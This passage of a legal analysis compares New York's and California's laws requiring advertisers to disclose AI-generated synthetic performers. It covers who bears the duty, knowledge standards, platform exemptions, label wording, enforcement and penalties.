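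Other law firms read the duty more widely. Manatt says it binds "advertisers and agencies", and Troutman Pepper Locke extends it to everyone who produces or creates such an advertisement. ArentFox Schiff says more tentatively that it "could presumably include" agencies. None explains how an agency would satisfy the words "any such property or service". Huamani reports that the 4As, the agencies' trade association, complained that the law would burden "brands (and their agencies)". But agencies could bear that burden through their contracts with clients even if the law did not bind them.

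The 1965 provision of section 396-b slightly supports the wider reading because it covers a dealer "or agent or employee thereof, hereinafter called person". If "person" has the same meaning in the new subdivision, an agency acting as the company's agent might share the duty. But the new subdivision still requires the person to deal in the property or service, and many agencies are independent contractors, so the literal reading fits the text better.

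The mattress company has to disclose only if it produced or created the video itself, and it could argue that it only wrote a brief and paid an invoice. The 1965 provision covers anyone who "causes, directly or indirectly" an advertisement to be made, but the new one has no such words. If a court accepted the company's argument and also read the law literally, neither the company nor the agency would have to label the video, and the law would miss many ordinary campaigns. A court would more likely hold that a company "produces" a video when it commissions, pays for and approves it, just as film producers usually produce films without operating the camera.

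### The brand and its agency in California

California's law applies to "any person", whether or not that person sells anything. It forbids anyone to "create and cause to be published" an unlabeled advertisement, so it covers only someone who does both. An agency that makes the mattress video and also buys the airtime must therefore include the label.

The answer is less clear if the agency hands over the finished file and the company places it. The agency has then created the video but not caused its publication, while the company has caused its publication but, taken literally, has not created it. The same problem arises if the company hires one agency to make the video and another to buy the airtime.

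The company could find some support in the bill's history. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version's exception for health care advertisements covered anyone who "creates or causes the creation of" such an advertisement, so legislators evidently knew how to cover a company that commissions someone else's work. But a court would probably treat the agency's work as the company's own, because any advertiser could otherwise avoid the law by hiring two suppliers.

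SB 1050 as enacted applies only to those who both create and publish an advertisement, so it leaves out a freelancer who generates the actor and sends off the file but has no part in publishing it. Summaries of the bill can mislead on this point. The California Senate floor analysis, for example, uses the wording "create or publish", which would make each act unlawful separately.

Influencers illustrate the difference between the states. Suppose the mattress company pays an influencer, who generates a synthetic presenter and posts the video herself. California's duty falls on her because she created the advertisement and caused its publication. Read literally, New York's law doesn't require her to disclose, because she doesn't deal in mattresses.

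The table assumes that everyone involved knows the actor is synthetic.

| Who | New York, literal reading | New York, wider reading | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that commissions and approves the video | Yes, if commissioning counts as producing | Yes, if commissioning counts as producing | Yes, if the agency's work counts as its own |
| Agency that makes the video but doesn't place it | No | Yes | Probably not |
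| Agency that makes and places the video | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platform or station that only carries it | No | No | No duty to label |

### Actual knowledge in New York

New York's duty applies only where the advertiser "has actual knowledge". It isn't enough that the mattress company should have guessed.

The statute doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. Suppose a junior designer at the mattress company generates the actor, and the marketing director approves the video believing the actor is a real person. The New York State Senate's original print of the bill would have expressly covered this case, because it applied where the advertiser "or agent or employee thereof" had actual knowledge. Legislators cut those words before passing the bill.

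The cut may mean that an employee's knowledge is no longer enough. Or legislators may have thought the words unnecessary, since courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, and the 1965 provision already defines "person" to include agents and employees. Croke Fairchild treats the question as unresolved. The designer's knowledge probably counts, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its managers ignorant.

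The law firm Croke Fairchild points out that thorough records of how an agency made an advertisement can supply the knowledge that triggers the duty to disclose. The firm still recommends keeping them, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court and partly because an advertiser needs the records to show that an exemption applies. CMS, another law firm, advises brands to make their agencies, studios and AI vendors flag synthetic performers.

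### Whether California requires any knowledge

SB 1050 contains no knowledge requirement of its own, but it provides that a violation "constitutes a violation of Section 17500", the central provision of California's False Advertising Law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that section covers statements that the advertiser knew, or should have known, were untrue or misleading. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether the "should have known" standard also applies to missing labels.

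One argument against carrying over the knowledge requirement is that under SB 1050, creating a covered advertisement and having it published without the label "constitutes" a violation of section 17500. On this reading, a prosecutor has nothing further to prove. Ashby also borrowed much of New York's wording without its actual-knowledge condition.

The Judiciary Committee's concern about broadcasters also suggests that the False Advertising Law's protections do not carry over automatically. Section 17502 of that law already exempted broadcasters and publishers who carry a misleading advertisement in good faith and without knowing that it is misleading, but the committee thought that the February draft could make them liable for a customer's missing label.

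On the other side, if a missing label violates section 17500, it seems natural to require knowledge, as section 17500 does. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, a comment on an earlier version, describes the bill as placing a kind of omission "within the reach of existing false advertising standards". A violation of section 17500 is also a misdemeanor, and according to the official digest reproduced on GovBuddy, SB 1050 expands the scope of a crime. Courts are generally reluctant to convict people over facts they could not have discovered.

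The text better supports the reading without a knowledge condition, at least in civil cases, though a court might still require some fault for a criminal conviction. ArentFox Schiff's description of California as "less forgiving" is accurate under either reading, because even the "should have known" standard covers careless advertisers who would not be liable under New York's law.

### An agency that doesn't tell its client

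Now suppose the agency never tells the mattress company that the actor is synthetic, and the company publishes the video without a label.

In New York the company has no duty, because it lacks actual knowledge. ArentFox Schiff recognizes this as a limited exception for advertisers whose agencies don't tell them a performer is synthetic. The agency does know, but on the literal reading it has no duty either, because it doesn't sell mattresses, so nobody has to label the video. The best practical argument for the wider reading is that it would avoid this result by binding the agency. The company might also have to label the video if a court attributed the agency's knowledge to it.

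In California, the agency must include the label if it both made and placed the video. The company's position depends on whether the agency's work counts as the company's own and whether section 17500's standard also applies. The next table assumes that the agency's work counts as the company's own.

| What the company knew | New York | California, no knowledge required | California, "should have known" |
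|---|---|---|---|
| The agency told it about the AI actor | Must label | Liable without a label | Liable without a label |
| Nobody told it, but the invoice listed no actor or film crew | No duty | Liable without a label | Probably liable |
| The agency assured it in writing that the actor was real | No duty | Liable without a label | Probably not liable |

If viewers then point out that the actor's fingers merge into the pillow, and the agency admits what it did, the company has actual knowledge from that day. New York's statute doesn't specify when the advertiser must have that knowledge, so a company that leaves the video running unlabeled would take a considerable risk. Croke Fairchild tells advertisers to check their running advertisements first.

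Contracts can reduce the problem. Cooley recommends requiring agencies to identify synthetic performers from the start, and Jablon and Malouf recommend indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. An indemnity would let the mattress company recover money from the agency, but it wouldn't remove the company's duty to the public.

### Platforms and broadcasters in New York

The online platform and the television station don't have to label the mattress video in New York. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-B*, the codified text on Public.Law, exempts "any medium used for advertising" that publishes or disseminates a violating advertisement. The exemption applies regardless of knowledge, so a station may air the unlabeled video even if its staff can see that the actor is synthetic.

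According to Croke Fairchild, the original bill granted the exemption only to those who fixed the problem within five days of written notice. Legislators dropped that condition, though several published summaries still describe it.

The exemption protects a medium only for carrying advertisements. A streaming service that generates a synthetic family to promote its own subscriptions is a seller advertising its own service, so it must label the video like anyone else. (The separate exemption for expressive works might help if the family came from one of its programs.)

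According to the New York State Senate's text, New York's law also neither limits nor enlarges the protection that section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act gives online services. That 1996 statute generally prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of content someone else supplied. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, for example, the victim can usually sue the user but not the network. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself helps to create.

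Section 230 covers online services, so it does not protect the television station's broadcasts. The station relies on New York's own exemption, while the platform can rely on both. Section 230 could matter more to a platform that offers advertisers a tool for generating actors. If the platform itself used the tool to make the mattress video, it would struggle to describe the actor as entirely someone else's content. Even then, under a literal reading of New York's law, the mattress company would be responsible for the label.

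### California's court-order procedure

In California, a platform or station that only carries the mattress video doesn't have to check it for synthetic performers or add a label. It may have to stop showing the video later, but only after these steps:

1. A court issues an order finding that the advertisement violates the law, or forbidding its creator to publish it.
2. Someone serves the platform or station with the order and enough information to identify the advertisement.
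3. The platform or station removes the advertisement, disables access to it or stops distributing it in California, and stops accepting payment for showing it further.

A complaint from SAG-AFTRA or a letter from a viewer would not be enough, even if it proved that the actor was synthetic. But the court order can come before a trial ends, because the statute expressly includes injunctions under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs temporary orders that courts can issue while a case is pending.

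The medium must act "as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible", with no fixed number of days. It doesn't have to refund the company's payments, search for similar advertisements or remove the video outside California. The statute doesn't specify what happens if the company adds a label and resubmits the video. The new version should be acceptable if the order concerned only the missing label, but a cautious station might want the court to confirm that.

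The procedure may be broader than legislators intended, because the order must find that the advertisement "violates this chapter", and the chapter contains the older false advertising rules as well as SB 1050. If the mattress video is correctly labeled but falsely claims that the mattress cures back pain, a court order against that claim would trigger the removal duty under the literal wording, because the video contains a synthetic performer and violates the chapter. The official digest, however, describes only orders finding a violation of SB 1050 itself.

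The California governor's press release says the law prohibits the continued use of any advertisement "found to be in violation". It leaves out the requirement that someone serve the medium with the order.

This procedure replaced the broader liability in Ashby's February draft, under which a station could have violated the law just by airing the mattress video. The April amendments that introduced the procedure also limited the labeling duty to people who create an advertisement and cause its publication. By June, the bill also excluded companies that cannot remove or stop an advertisement, such as service providers that pass the signal along.

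In August, TechNet and its allies welcomed the limits on distributors' liability but still argued that the bill exposed "advertisers and media" to lawsuits over whether a label was clear enough. This claim is doubtful for a station that only carries advertisements, since it has no duty to label them. It is stronger for local stations that make commercials for small businesses. A station that generates an actor for a mattress shop's commercial and then airs it has arguably both created the advertisement and caused its publication.

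SB 1050 has no clause about section 230, but the federal law still applies. An online platform could argue that section 230 protects it even from a duty to remove the mattress video, because someone else supplied the video. The platform would have less reason to argue this once a court had ruled against the video.

### Advertisers outside the two states

Suppose the mattress company is based in Ohio and made its video there.

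New York's disclosure provision doesn't mention geography. The 1965 provision in the same section applies to advertisements placed before the public "in this state", but legislators didn't repeat those words in the new one. Crowell & Moring nevertheless says the law applies to any company whose advertisements reach New York consumers, wherever it is based. ArentFox Schiff tells advertisers to assume the same. Croke Fairchild recommends that assumption as a precaution but considers the question open.

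The Ohio company should expect to label a video that it aims at viewers in Buffalo, because the law exists to inform New York consumers. Its duty is less clear if it advertises only on an Ohio news site that a few New Yorkers happen to visit. Because of the missing words, the literal text also covers a company in Albany that makes a video solely for Ohio television, although the label would not benefit any New York consumer. A court would probably require some connection with New York's public.

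California's law defines an advertising medium partly by whether it makes advertisements available "to consumers in this state". The advertiser can be anywhere, so the Ohio company must comply if it puts its video on a national platform that serves Californians.

Read literally, that covers the company even if it tells the platform to show the video only in Ohio, because the platform still shows other advertisements to Californians. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* describes the law more narrowly, as covering advertisements "shown in California". A court would probably apply it that way, since the findings concern consumers' interest in knowing what they are watching, and the removal duty applies only within California.

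An advertiser could run a labeled version of an advertisement in New York and California and an unlabeled one elsewhere, which is easy enough on local television. ArentFox Schiff notes that restricting an advertisement by location is sometimes impractical on social media, so New York's law could effectively become a national standard for some kinds of advertising. The Ohio company may find it simpler to label every copy.

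## What the disclosure must say and how it must appear

New York's statute gives advertisers very little guidance on how to word a disclosure or where to put it. California's supplies a definition and two model sentences, but legislators removed its rules on placement and duration before passing it.

### New York's undefined standard

The text published by the New York State Senate requires the advertiser to "conspicuously disclose in such advertisement that a synthetic performer is in such advertisement". It doesn't define "conspicuously" or set any wording, type size, position or duration, so advertisers have to work out these details themselves. Huamani reports that Hochul called the duty a "simple, honest disclosure".

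The sentence requires the disclosure to be in the advertisement itself, so a notice on the company's website, or on the page that opens after a click, isn't enough. The disclosure must also say that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. A car commercial that prints "we use AI responsibly" in huge letters doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't tell viewers whether the driver is a real person.

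Falcon Rappaport & Berkman contrast the law with consumer statutes that define "conspicuous" by type size or closeness to a claim, and conclude that New York leaves such details to the advertiser's judgment. The advertiser does make those choices when designing the label, but in a lawsuit a court would decide whether the label was conspicuous, and it might disagree with the advertiser.

As of 31 August 2026, almost twelve weeks after the law took effect, Croke Fairchild knew of no guidance from the New York attorney general. The firm warns that no wording guarantees compliance until the attorney general or a court interprets the requirement. In January, Cooley noted that, without a definition, enforcement and market practice could shape what labels contain and where they appear.

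Lawyers borrow the test for "clear and conspicuous" disclosures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. Croke Fairchild uses it as a practical benchmark and says the label should be close to the content it concerns, with a size, contrast and duration that let people notice and understand it. The advertiser shouldn't hide the label in fine print or behind a link. ArentFox Schiff gives similar advice and adds that flashing a label briefly on the screen isn't enough. Croke Fairchild also recommends writing the label in the language of the advertisement when a campaign addresses New Yorkers who don't speak English.

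This advice is sensible, but most of it isn't in the statute. A New York court could accept a label on the opposite side of the screen from the performer if viewers clearly saw it.

### California's definition and model sentences

California's final text, on GovBuddy, defines a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is "difficult to miss, easily understandable" and presented so that a reasonable consumer would "notice, read, and comprehend" it. The medium, format and context of the advertisement all count. A separate provision requires wording "substantially similar" to one of two sentences:

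- "this performance features a synthetic performer"
- "no human performer is depicted"

An advertiser therefore has to get both the wording and the presentation right, so a disclosure fails if it uses the wrong sentence in large type or a model sentence in tiny grey letters.

It is unclear how far the wording may differ from the models. "This ad features a synthetic performer" is surely close enough. "The woman in this video isn't real" is riskier, because it shares almost no words with either model and the statute requires similar wording, not just a similar meaning. Many viewers would understand it faster than "synthetic performer", a phrase probably unfamiliar to most people outside advertising and the law. But a court is very unlikely to hold that the legislature's own sentence is too difficult to understand, so the technical phrase is the safer choice.

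The statute doesn't mention other languages. A faithful Spanish translation of a model sentence should count as substantially similar, and it would probably work better in a Spanish-language commercial than the English original, because some of the audience could not understand the English.

Health advertisements get no special wording. SB 1146, the health care advertising bill, stalled in an Assembly committee on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

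### What California dropped

Ashby's February version was more demanding. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists three minimum requirements. The label had to appear "in close proximity to the synthetic performer", be shown in a manner and for a duration sufficient for a reasonable consumer to understand that the performer was not a real human being, and use wording like the model sentences.

In its letter of 8 June, the coalition led by TechNet (2026) objected to requiring a "55-character text disclosure" on the face of the advertisement near the performer, saying this could be technically difficult in some formats. It wanted disclosures that were "readily accessible" and suited to each kind of advertisement.

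Three days later, amendments removed the proximity and duration rules but kept the wording rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "less prescriptive", although its analysis still reprints the coalition's complaint about the older text. At a hearing on 16 June, TechNet's Robert Boykin thanked legislators for replacing a label he called "rigid" with something more flexible, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

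The complaint about length was overstated. The longer model sentence, which then ended "a synthetic digital performer", had 55 characters, but the bill also offered one with only 30. Legislators deleted "digital" in August, shortening the longer sentence to 47 characters.

Removing the duration rule probably changed little. The remaining definition already excludes a label that disappears after half a second, because nobody could read and comprehend it in that time.

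Losing the proximity rule matters more when an advertisement mixes real and synthetic people. In a bank's commercial, a real couple might sit across a desk from an AI-generated adviser. The February text would have required the label to be near the adviser, showing viewers which of the three was synthetic. Under the enacted law, the bank can put the label at the bottom of the screen, so viewers learn that someone in the scene is synthetic but may guess wrong about who it is. New York's statute has the same weakness.

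The proximity rule would have been awkward to keep once the bill covered audio, because a label can't be placed near a voice on the radio.

California's enacted law is still stricter than New York's about the disclosure's wording, and it sets a defined standard, while New York's relies on one undefined word. Neither statute specifies where in the advertisement the disclosure must appear or how many seconds it must last. A New York advertiser who follows its lawyers' advice to use the FTC's standard as a benchmark will end up with a label much like the one California's February draft required, near the performer and on screen long enough to read.

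### Five labels tested

In the table's example, an insurance company's thirty-second online video shows an AI-generated woman recommending a travel policy, so it needs a label in both states. The table assumes the label is legible and stays on screen long enough to read, except where its location is the problem. "Judgment" marks answers that neither text settles.

| Label | New York | California |
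|---|---|---|
| "This performance features a synthetic performer" | Passes | Passes |
| "No human performer is depicted", with real actors also on screen | Probably fails (judgment) | Probably fails (judgment) |
| "AI-generated" | Passes if it clearly refers to her (judgment) | Probably fails (judgment) |
| "Made with AI", inside a platform's menu | Fails | Fails |
| "#SyntheticPerformer" at the start of the caption | May pass (judgment) | Doubtful (judgment) |

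The first label uses California's statutory term and states the fact that New York requires. A New York official might still ask whether ordinary viewers understand it. Croke Fairchild suggests adding plainer language to the statutory term where there is room, which would address that concern.

The label "No human performer is depicted" works in California if everyone on screen is synthetic. If a real actor plays the woman's customer, the label is false, even though it matches the statute word for word. SB 1050 leaves California's other rules on misleading advertising intact, so the company could break those rules by using it. Viewers who recognize the actor may also disregard the label altogether. The same objection applies in New York, where the law provides no model sentence for the company to cite in its defense, so the company should use the first label.

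If a human narrator speaks over an entirely synthetic cast, the disclosure sentence is probably still true, because "depicted" most naturally refers to what viewers see.

The label "AI-generated" is ambiguous because it could describe the woman, the airport behind her, the music or the script. Reed Smith read New York's law as requiring the advertiser to disclose that the person isn't real. The label doesn't quite disclose that, since AI can also generate a picture of a real person. It would probably satisfy New York's law if it were printed beside the woman's face, but it might not in a corner of the screen. It probably fails in California wherever it appears, because it doesn't refer to a performer or a human.

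"AI-generated performer" is a considerably better label than "AI-generated" alone. Croke Fairchild suggests it for New York, and it has a reasonable chance of complying in California, where a court would have to decide whether "AI-generated" is a close enough substitute for "synthetic". New York's law probably also covers figures that artists built with conventional graphics, and for those "computer-generated" would be accurate but "AI-generated" would not.

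A "Made with AI" label in a menu fails in both states because most viewers never open the menu, and a disclosure they have to look for is neither conspicuous nor difficult to miss. If the platform displays the phrase on the video itself, the result is about the same as for "AI-generated".

Such automatic labels show where a file came from, so they wouldn't tell anyone that the woman in the insurance video is synthetic. An AI-generated landscape could carry the same marker. Advertisers may still be tempted to rely on these labels, because California is about to have more of them. The state's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden data identifying their output and to offer users the option of a visible marker, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explains. A related law requires large platforms to show users this kind of data from early 2027, when SB 1050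 also takes effect.

Whether a hashtag is an adequate disclosure depends heavily on its wording and position. Dynamis LLP's *AI Disclosure in 2026*, a law firm's note to brands and influencers, explains that a hashtag buried among a dozen others fails the FTC's standard. It would very likely fail both state laws too. It is less clear whether "#SyntheticPerformer" at the start of a sponsored post's caption would comply. In New York, the company would have to show that the caption is part of the advertisement, which seems right if the company wrote it, and that people watching the video would notice it. In California, a further problem is that two words run together are not much like either model sentence. "#AI" would be less likely to comply in either state.

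A compliant label doesn't make a deceptive advertisement lawful. At the June hearing, SAG-AFTRA's representative, Shane Gusman, gave the hypothetical example of a synthetic teenager in an acne-cream commercial with before-and-after pictures of a miraculous recovery. A label would tell viewers that the teenager doesn't exist, but the pictures would still suggest results that no customer had. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, from the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, BBB National Programs, states that a disclosure can clarify a claim but can't cure deception. Croke Fairchild adds that a federal rule prohibits fabricated customer testimonials even when they are labeled.

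### Radio, six-second videos and small banners

Only California requires disclosures in audio-only ads, but its definition fits radio poorly because a reasonable consumer must be able to "read" the disclosure. A spoken disclosure should still comply, since the definition takes the medium into account and legislators deliberately covered audio. For the same reasons, an advertiser who argued that the word "read" makes the duty meaningless for audio should lose.

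A radio ad's disclosure must be spoken. "This performance features a synthetic performer" suits radio better than the other model disclosure, because "depicted" is an odd word for a voice. The line takes about two and a half seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The synthetic voice can say it, because the statute doesn't require a human to. The disclosure must be difficult to miss, so a rapid mumble like those that often end car commercials would be a poor choice. A line in a podcast's written notes would be worse, because most listeners won't see it.

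Two and a half seconds is a small part of a thirty-second commercial but about two-fifths of a six-second one. Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association warned at the June hearing that disclosure would pose operational challenges in "extremely short" audio advertisements. The enacted law has no exception for them. An advertiser could shorten the label to "synthetic performer", which takes about a second to say, but it is again a matter of judgment whether two words are substantially similar to a full sentence.

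A six-second video is easier, because text can stay on screen while the performer talks. The cautious course is to show the disclosure for all six seconds in type people can read on a phone. Neither law requires that, and a label shown for three seconds might well be enough if nothing else on screen distracts from it. A label that appears only in the final second, under the company's logo and web address, probably isn't enough.

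On-screen text can also disclose a synthetic voice-over in a video. However, if real actors appear in the video, "this performance features a synthetic performer" may lead viewers to suspect that one of them is synthetic. "This performance features a synthetic voice" would be more informative, and it should be similar enough to the model wording because it changes only one word.

Small banners have little room for a disclosure. A common size for mobile phones is 320 by 50 pixels, and a 47-character sentence in small type would take up most of the width. The 30-character model disclosure fits better, where it is true. RollWorks' *New York*, an advertising platform's help page for its customers, suggests "Ad Contains Synthetic Performer", which has 31 characters and should also be close enough to California's wording. It is uncertain whether California's law covers still banners, but New York's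 very likely does.

New York requires the disclosure to be in the advertisement, so it is a bad idea to use a small "i" symbol on a banner that opens an explanation. California's text doesn't contain that wording, so a full label printed directly beneath the banner might comply there, but an explanation behind a symbol would still be too easy to miss.

### One label for both states

Companies with national campaigns want a single label. Patack complained that her member companies find it very hard to set up practices that comply with state laws whose standards are very different. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman ask whether one approach can satisfy several states, and Jablon and Malouf warn that companies can't assume compliance in one state will satisfy the other.

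The warning is correct for a company that starts with New York's law. "This ad includes an AI-created person", another of Croke Fairchild's suggestions, should be acceptable in New York but may differ too much from California's model wording. A company that starts with California's law could use "This performance features a synthetic performer", which should satisfy both laws if it is inside the advertisement and easy to read. New York doesn't forbid California's wording, and the sentence stays true when real actors also appear.

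A company with more space could write "This performance features a synthetic performer: an AI-generated person who does not exist". The first half follows California's model and the second explains it. Using the same label in both states has little downside even when only one requires it, because the statement is accurate in either place. New York, for example, probably doesn't require a label for a synthetic voice-over.

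Croke Fairchild points out that the European Union's AI Act has imposed its own labeling duties since 2 August 2026, and that a disclosure designed for the state laws won't necessarily satisfy the EU act, or vice versa.

The wordings published so far are suggestions from lawyers and an advertising platform, not labels from real campaigns, so it is too early to describe a market practice. David Donovan, president of the New York State Broadcasters Association, told Huamani in June that local stations were ready to comply, but he did not describe what viewers would see. RollWorks suggests a light-hearted label to its customers, "No Humans Used (or harmed) in this Ad. AI Generated". This might comply in New York, but in California it resembles the model sentences less than it seems to, and it would be false if a real actor appeared in the ad.

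## Who can enforce each law and what a violation costs

New York's penalty is $1,000 for a first missing label and $5,000 for each later one, but its statute doesn't specify who can collect the money. California's SB 1050 makes a missing label a violation of the state's False Advertising Law and allows enforcement under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors and some injured private parties sue over unlawful business practices. Each of those older laws has a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and SB 1050 adds no new one. In both states the total depends mostly on how a court counts violations, and neither new statute explains how to count them.

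### New York's unnamed enforcer

The New York sums are civil penalties, which a business pays to the government without a criminal conviction. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a violation "shall result in" a penalty of the stated amount. The words "up to" don't appear, so a judge has no obvious power to set a lower penalty for a small business than for a large one.

Lawyers expect New York's attorney general, Letitia James, to bring the cases. Croke Fairchild points to section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets her sue a business for repeated or persistent illegal acts. That section treats conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single unlabeled commercial could be enough. Consumers must rely on her office to enforce the law, according to Net Influencer's *New York AI disclosure law draws first complaints*, which relays a Bloomberg Law article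 from around September.

The attorney general could probably collect civil penalties in a suit under section 63(12), although an advertiser could object that the section provides for injunctions, restitution and damages but doesn't mention civil penalties. The legislature set a penalty for violations and must have meant somebody to collect it, and the attorney general is the official who normally sues on the state's behalf.

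A missing label isn't a crime in New York. Section 396-b does contain a misdemeanor, but it applies to the 1965 provision on dealers' advertisements.

The attorney general can also use section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's general ban on deceptive business practices. DLA Piper (2026) explains that an enforcer using a general deception law must show a material misrepresentation that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, which the synthetic performer law does not require. But section 349 does not require actual knowledge, so it might apply to an advertiser whose agency never told it that the performer was synthetic.

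New York's recent FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general sue over unfair or abusive conduct as well as deceptive conduct, while private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception (Orrick, *State Attorney General Update*, 2026). She might therefore sue an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer to exploit lonely or elderly viewers, even if nothing the performer said was false.

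### Six months of enforcement in New York

Public reports show no lawsuit, investigation or settlement by New York under the synthetic performer law as of early December 2026. Regulators often investigate in private, so the attorney general's office may have opened investigations it hasn't announced.

Net Influencer reported that citizens were already contacting the office with complaints by about September. It didn't say how many complaints there were or name any advertisers.

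On 17 November James announced a unit for AI cases, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), for which her office was still hiring. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that her office cited the synthetic performer law among the laws it can use against AI harms. But advertising labels are unlikely to be the unit's first priority. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will focus on privacy, cybersecurity, scams and online safety, and will lead enforcement of a law on the safety of advanced AI models from 1 January 2027.

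California has no enforcement record yet, because SB 1050 isn't in force.

### Private lawsuits in New York

The New York law does not expressly give consumers a right to sue. Courts sometimes infer such a right from a statute's purpose, but a court would have little reason to do so here because the legislature chose a penalty that goes to the government.

Plaintiffs' lawyers may instead sue under section 349, which allows private suits. National Law Review's *New Artificial Intelligence Advertising Law Alert!* (2025) predicts that they may base a deceptive-practices claim on a missing label. A plaintiff who wins under section 349 recovers the actual loss or $50, whichever is greater, and a judge can increase the award if the business acted willfully. One person has little reason to sue for $50, but a business could face serious liability if lawyers can combine thousands of buyers' claims.

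Under subdivision 5, the synthetic performer law does not "limit, reduce, or enlarge" anyone's rights under other laws. A plaintiff who could have sued over a deceptive advertisement in 2025 can therefore still do so, but can't win just by proving that the label was missing.

The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reasoned similarly in *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013). Buyers of furniture-protection plans argued that the seller had violated section 395-a of the General Business Law, which has no private right to sue, and that this automatically violated section 349. The court rejected the argument because it would have let the buyers get around the legislature's decision not to allow private suits under section 395-a. The same reasoning should apply to section 396-b, which is nearby in the same statute and also lacks a private right to sue.

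So the plaintiff must show that the advertisement itself was misleading in a way that mattered, and that it caused an injury. A buyer of the skin cream could reasonably argue that the generated woman's smooth skin looked like evidence that the cream works, even though no real person used it in the video. That argument would be much weaker against an insurance company whose generated woman only reads out the price of a policy.

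Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, says "it's not immediately obvious that there's harm" when somebody merely appears real. Samantha Rothaus, another advertising lawyer, sees more danger in wholly fictional influencers, because followers who don't know the influencer is fictional can be misled. Both are probably right, since few people care who the actor in a bank commercial is, but a follower may trust an influencer's apparent experience with a product for months.

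The skin-cream buyer would also have to prove injury. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers argued that they would never have bought cigarettes if the manufacturers had been honest about addiction. The Court of Appeals held that this wasn't an injury under section 349, because the smokers were describing the deception itself and not a separate harm. The buyer would therefore have to show something more, for example that the advertisement allowed the company to charge a higher price.

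### Prosecutors in California

The two older laws determine who can enforce SB 1050 and what a violation costs, according to the one-sentence enforcement clause in GovBuddy's copy of the final text.

The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 17206* (2026). The attorney general, any district attorney, and the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 residents can sue for it in the name of the people of California. Some other city and county lawyers can also sue in narrower circumstances.

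The False Advertising Law has a separate penalty, also of up to $2,500. It applies to anyone who violates "any provision of this chapter", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. The legislature put SB 1050 in that chapter, so the penalty covers a missing label directly. More people can also sue, because the law includes city attorneys from cities of any size. The city attorney of Fresno, for example, could sue under the False Advertising Law without the district attorney's consent.

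Steptoe (2024) cites *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), in which the California Supreme Court allowed a county prosecutor to seek penalties for conduct outside the county. Any of the state's 58 district attorneys could therefore bring a case covering an advertisement's whole California audience. New York has one likely enforcer, so advertisers there face fewer officials who might bring a case.

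Local prosecutors have some financial incentive to bring cases. Under section 17536, the county keeps the entire penalty if its district attorney brings the case, but a city splits the penalty equally with the county if the city attorney does. The prosecutors must spend the money on enforcing consumer protection laws.

A California judge must impose a penalty for each violation but can choose any amount up to the maximum. Both laws tell the judge to consider any of these factors that a party raises:

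- how serious the misconduct was, and how many violations there were
- how long it lasted and how persistent it was
- whether the defendant acted willfully
- the defendant's assets, debts and net worth

Under SB 1050, a furniture shop that misunderstood the law and added a label the next morning could argue for a very small penalty, while a large advertiser that removed its labels because they reduced sales should expect to pay close to the maximum. In New York, each would owe $1,000 for a first violation if it had actual knowledge that the performer was synthetic.

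Prosecutors can also ask for an injunction against running the advertisement without a label. Ignoring the injunction costs more than the original violation. Section 17207, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional breach of an Unfair Competition Law injunction and treats each day of continuing conduct as a separate breach. An advertiser that ignored an injunction for thirty days could owe up to $180,000 for one advertisement.

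### Whether California's two penalties add up

An advertiser could argue that the legislature meant only one of the $2,500 penalties to apply, the one under the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 1050 mentions enforcement only under that law.

The statutes suggest that a court can impose penalties under both the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. Section 17205 of the Unfair Competition Law and section 17534.5 of the False Advertising Law make their penalties cumulative, so a court can add them to penalties under other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. SB 1050 doesn't provide otherwise. It says that a violation "may," rather than must, be enforced under the Unfair Competition Law, and it preserves the remedies available under both laws.

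Section 17536 allows either its civil penalty or the criminal punishment, but not both, for violations of one older rule, section 17530. SB 1050 contains no such exception, so a prosecutor can ask for both, up to a total of $5,000 for each violation. A judge who thought this excessive could lower both amounts.

### The California misdemeanor

In California, a missing label can lead to up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, because violating section 17500 of the False Advertising Law is a misdemeanor. The person who created the advertisement and had it published could be the one jailed.

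The legislature was aware that SB 1050 creates or changes a crime or its penalty. California normally has to reimburse local governments for costs that a new state law imposes on them, but the legislature denied reimbursement in the bill's last section because any such costs would result from that change in criminal law. This wording is standard in California bills, so it doesn't show that legislators wanted prosecutors to seek jail time for advertising managers.

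Prosecutions will probably be rare. A prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt and might also have to prove some degree of knowledge. A civil suit is easier to win, and its penalties grow with the number of violations. Still, the possibility of a criminal record might deter an employee who is asked to leave out a label. New York's law has no criminal penalties.

### What a private plaintiff in California must have lost

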